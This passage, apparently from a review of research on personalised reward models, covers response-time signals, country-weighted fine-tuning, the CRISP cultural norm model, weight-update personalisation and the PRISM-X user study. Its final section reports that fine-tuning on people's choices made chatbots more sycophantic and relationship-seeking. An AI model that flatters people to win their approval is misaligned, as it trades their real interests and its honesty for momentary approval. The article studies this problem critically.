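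Sun and colleagues prove that some prediction errors remain for certain people even with unlimited comparisons. The proof covers only this simplified network, though they describe adaptation from choices alone as impossible. In the example, the person picks the more accurate response 98.2% of the time, so an ordinary logistic regression on their choices would recover the right weight, ln(0.982/0.018) = 4.

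Their remedy is to add response times, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up at a rate equal to the score gap until it reaches a threshold. This implies

score gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

The model predicts an average time of 0.1205 units for the new person's choices about accuracy, and dividing 0.964 by 0.241 gives the correct weight of 4. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2, a larger network, with and without response times.

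| People tested | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, outside the range in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, similar to those in training, 16 examples each | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real food choices, held-out group, 16 examples each | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times clearly helped with unfamiliar simulated people, but the simulation generated those times from the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The food data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, and the held-out group may not have had unusual preferences. The network also received each person's ratings of the foods, so it only had to learn how people combined those ratings.

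The method may be harder to apply to chatbots, because reading two long responses takes time regardless of how strongly a person prefers one. The theory also averages choices and response times over many people with identical weights, and a developer would first have to find those people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

### The person's country

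A developer with too little data on each person can pool the data from a group. Oh and colleagues, whose tests in seven countries showed uneven gains from ordinary fine-tuning, also propose a way to weight each country's data. The country does not enter the model as text; it determines which of several fine-tuned reward models to use. Their method, steerable cultural preference optimisation, has three steps:

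- A global reward model scores both responses in each comparison from the country.
- A filter keeps the comparisons where the global model gives the country's preferred response a probability below a threshold, initially 50%.
- Each remaining comparison gets a weight, and the country's model learns from the weighted data.

The weight is

W = min(1, exp[(r_global(chosen) − r_global(rejected)) / T])

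where T controls how quickly the weight falls. With T = 1, a comparison where the global model scores the chosen response 0.2 lower counts for 0.82, and one where it scores it 3 lower counts for 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. But strong disagreement could also be the clearest evidence that a country's preferences differ.

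The table shows average accuracy for two starting models. The middle column covers only the comparisons where the country's raters disagreed with the global model, so the global model scores zero there by definition.

| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant, all comparisons | OpenAssistant, disagreements only | Tülu 3, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
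| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

The best version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points with OpenAssistant and by about 0.2 with Tülu 3. With filtering alone, the model learned to contradict the global model, which made it worse on the many comparisons where the country and the global model agreed. The tuned version did best overall with OpenAssistant, but predicted only 29% of the choices that set a country apart. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on those comparisons as a possible sign of bias, so they do not treat the 29% as a failure.

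They also compared the models' scores with national survey answers. The average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but they reported results for only four countries, chosen because the method had done best there in the first test. In Australia, one of the four, similarity fell slightly.

These results do not establish that country is a sound way to group people's preferences. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and that their data are all in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel. A reward model for a country split 51 to 49 also has the same problem as a global model for a divided population.

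### Norms that the scene leaves unstated

Sometimes the relevant context is an unstated social norm. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for such cases. They collected 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and had a language model turn them into everyday scenes that call for a decision. A second model tried to answer without seeing the norm, and a third checked whether the scene contained enough clues without revealing the norm. This produced 4,192 usable scenes from 19 cultures.

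GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, then scored various responses to each scene from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues turned the scores into pairwise preferences and trained the reward model on them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model takes as input the name of the culture, the scene, the question and the response, but not the norm.

In one scene, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present. The dataset's norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a response that thanked everyone warmly and saved the present for later, while the CRISP model preferred opening it at once.

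Yuan and colleagues had each model pick the best of 16 responses on their own test, NormCompass, and on CultureForest, an existing test with a different scoring method.

| How the response was picked | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| General reward model, 4 billion parameters | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| General reward model, 70 billion parameters | 3.83 | 55.4 |
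| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest. Training a small chatbot with CRISP raised its NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.69, and adding a reward for reasoning that drew on the right norm raised it to 3.86. But training with CRISP alone lowered answer quality in scenes where the chatbot had already clearly identified the norm.

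The NormCompass results are partly circular, because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Two people scored 100 responses and agreed with GPT about as well as with each other. But they could see the norm while scoring, so their agreement shows that GPT applied the norms sensibly, but not that people in those cultures hold them. CultureForest is the more independent test.

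CRISP also needs someone to name the culture. If an Indian engineer leaves the Berlin office of a Japanese company, the model's answer may depend on whether the developer labels the culture Indian, German or Japanese. Yuan and colleagues caution against inferring how individuals will behave from their cultural identity.

### Whether models learn from the choices they are given

A model can take someone's earlier choices as input and still fail to use them properly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a simulated user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same after the swap.

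On one dataset, adding the history raised accuracy on the training comparisons from 48% to 97%, so the models did use it, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. Some methods use past questions deliberately. In one method described in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model summarises a user's past questions as a persona. The persona may capture the user's interests, but the questions do not show which answers the user liked.

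Wang and colleagues instead use each earlier choice to adjust some of the model's weights:

W_new = W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the step size. Reversing every choice in the user's history exactly reverses the adjustment. If the shared model favours a response by 0.5 and the history adds 1, the gap is 1.5. Reversing the history makes the gap −0.5, so the model now favours the other response. If the shared model favours the response by 2, it is still ahead by 1 after the reversal, as it should be when nearly everyone prefers the same response.

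With this method, 78% of predictions changed after a reversal. Accuracy on three datasets was 75%, 64% and 61%, compared with 53%, 60% and 51% when the same small model received the history as text. A model with no personal information scored 50%, 58% and 49%. All the users were simulated, so the test shows that the method can learn preferences that follow a consistent rule, but real people's preferences may not follow one.

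### How many choices each person must supply

Estimates of how many choices a model needs range from three to more than thirty, depending on the data and the method.

| Data | Accuracy by number of earlier choices |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 1: 59.8%, 2: 64.6%, 3: 72.7%, 4: 72.5% |
| Real food choices, held-out group, with response times | 4: 60.5%, 8: 66.7%, 16: 70.5% |
| Five simulated profiles | 0: 52.8%, 2: 63.7%, 8: 69.6%, 32: 76.2% |

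The Chatbot Arena figures come from *P-GenRM* (2026), which recommends using three choices per person. Its test stopped at four, so a much longer history might bring further gains. The simulated profiles are from Pitis and colleagues, who had GPT-4 infer a written profile from the choices. Even with 32 choices, the model scored below the 80.3% it reached with the true profile.

The number of choices a model needs also depends on the person. For one simulated profile, whose tastes ran against the model's default assumptions, two choices raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and 32 raised it to 76%. For another, 32 choices raised it only from 53% to 61%. A model built on named features may need less data, and *FaST* (2025) reports that one such model kept its accuracy on one dataset with as few as 16 examples.

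Most people supply few choices for a reward model to learn from. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons for each new user in a dataset of Reddit summaries, but in PRISM it has to use all the available data because each participant had so few conversations. *PerSPL* (2026) has the model predict each user's preferences between further responses, then trains it on those predictions. This can make better use of the user's actual choices, but it adds no new evidence about the user, and the training could reinforce an early mistake.

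### Personalised models tested on real people

A personalised model has to beat one trained on everyone's choices together, which is harder than beating a model with no such training. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices in the PRISM dataset made by 278 people who were not in its training data. *P-GenRM* reports 65% to 68% for its personalised versions on the same dataset. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gain from personalisation is unlikely to be large.

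Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, made the comparison directly. They invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions;
- a Llama model fine-tuned on all participants' choices together;
- a Llama model fine-tuned with a separate set of learned numbers for each participant.

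People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but individual fine-tuning was only marginally better than pooled fine-tuning. One reason may be that people with different tastes also ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn some of those differences from the prompts. Some participants' tastes may also have changed in two years. For someone who was not in the training data, the individual version uses a generic profile and so offers no personalisation.

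Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots much as people did overall, but they predicted individual judgements much worse than people's own repeated answers did. This weakens the evidence from simulated users for the methods of Pitis, Wang and their colleagues, because those methods are meant to capture individual differences.

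*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) concludes that the person a personalised answer is for should ideally judge it. Other people's judgements are not a good substitute. In the paper's study, trained annotators agreed only moderately about such answers, and reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators' ratings.

### Mistakes and flattery in past choices

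Even a person's own choices may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Like any model fitted to choices, a personalised reward model can reproduce a person's lapses and learn their weakness for praise. *PRISM-X* provides some evidence of this. Fine-tuning made the chatbots wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded these traits in the experiment's short conversations. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which they did not measure. Both fine-tuned models had the problem, so it comes from training on people's immediate reactions rather than from personalisation specifically. But a chatbot with access to a person's history could still flatter them more effectively.

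Comparing a person's choices with a global model, as Oh and colleagues do for countries, would reduce the influence of unusual lapses. It would not correct for flattery if most raters also reward it, because the global model would have learned to favor flattering answers too. Response times do not solve the problem either, since someone can choose the flattering answer quickly.

Another reply is to ask people what they want. Participants in *PRISM-X* were more favourable to methods that ask for their preferences explicitly than to methods that infer them from chat history or demographics. But what people say they want can conflict with what they choose. Suppose someone has written that a chatbot should tell them when they are wrong, yet has chosen the answer that agreed with them in eight of ten comparisons. A model fitted to the choices gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) =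 1.39, while a model that follows the statement favours correction. More comparisons would not settle whether the statement or the choices should count as the context. If the model instead turns the choices into a written profile, as Pitis and colleagues propose, the person can read that they seem to like being agreed with and edit the profile.
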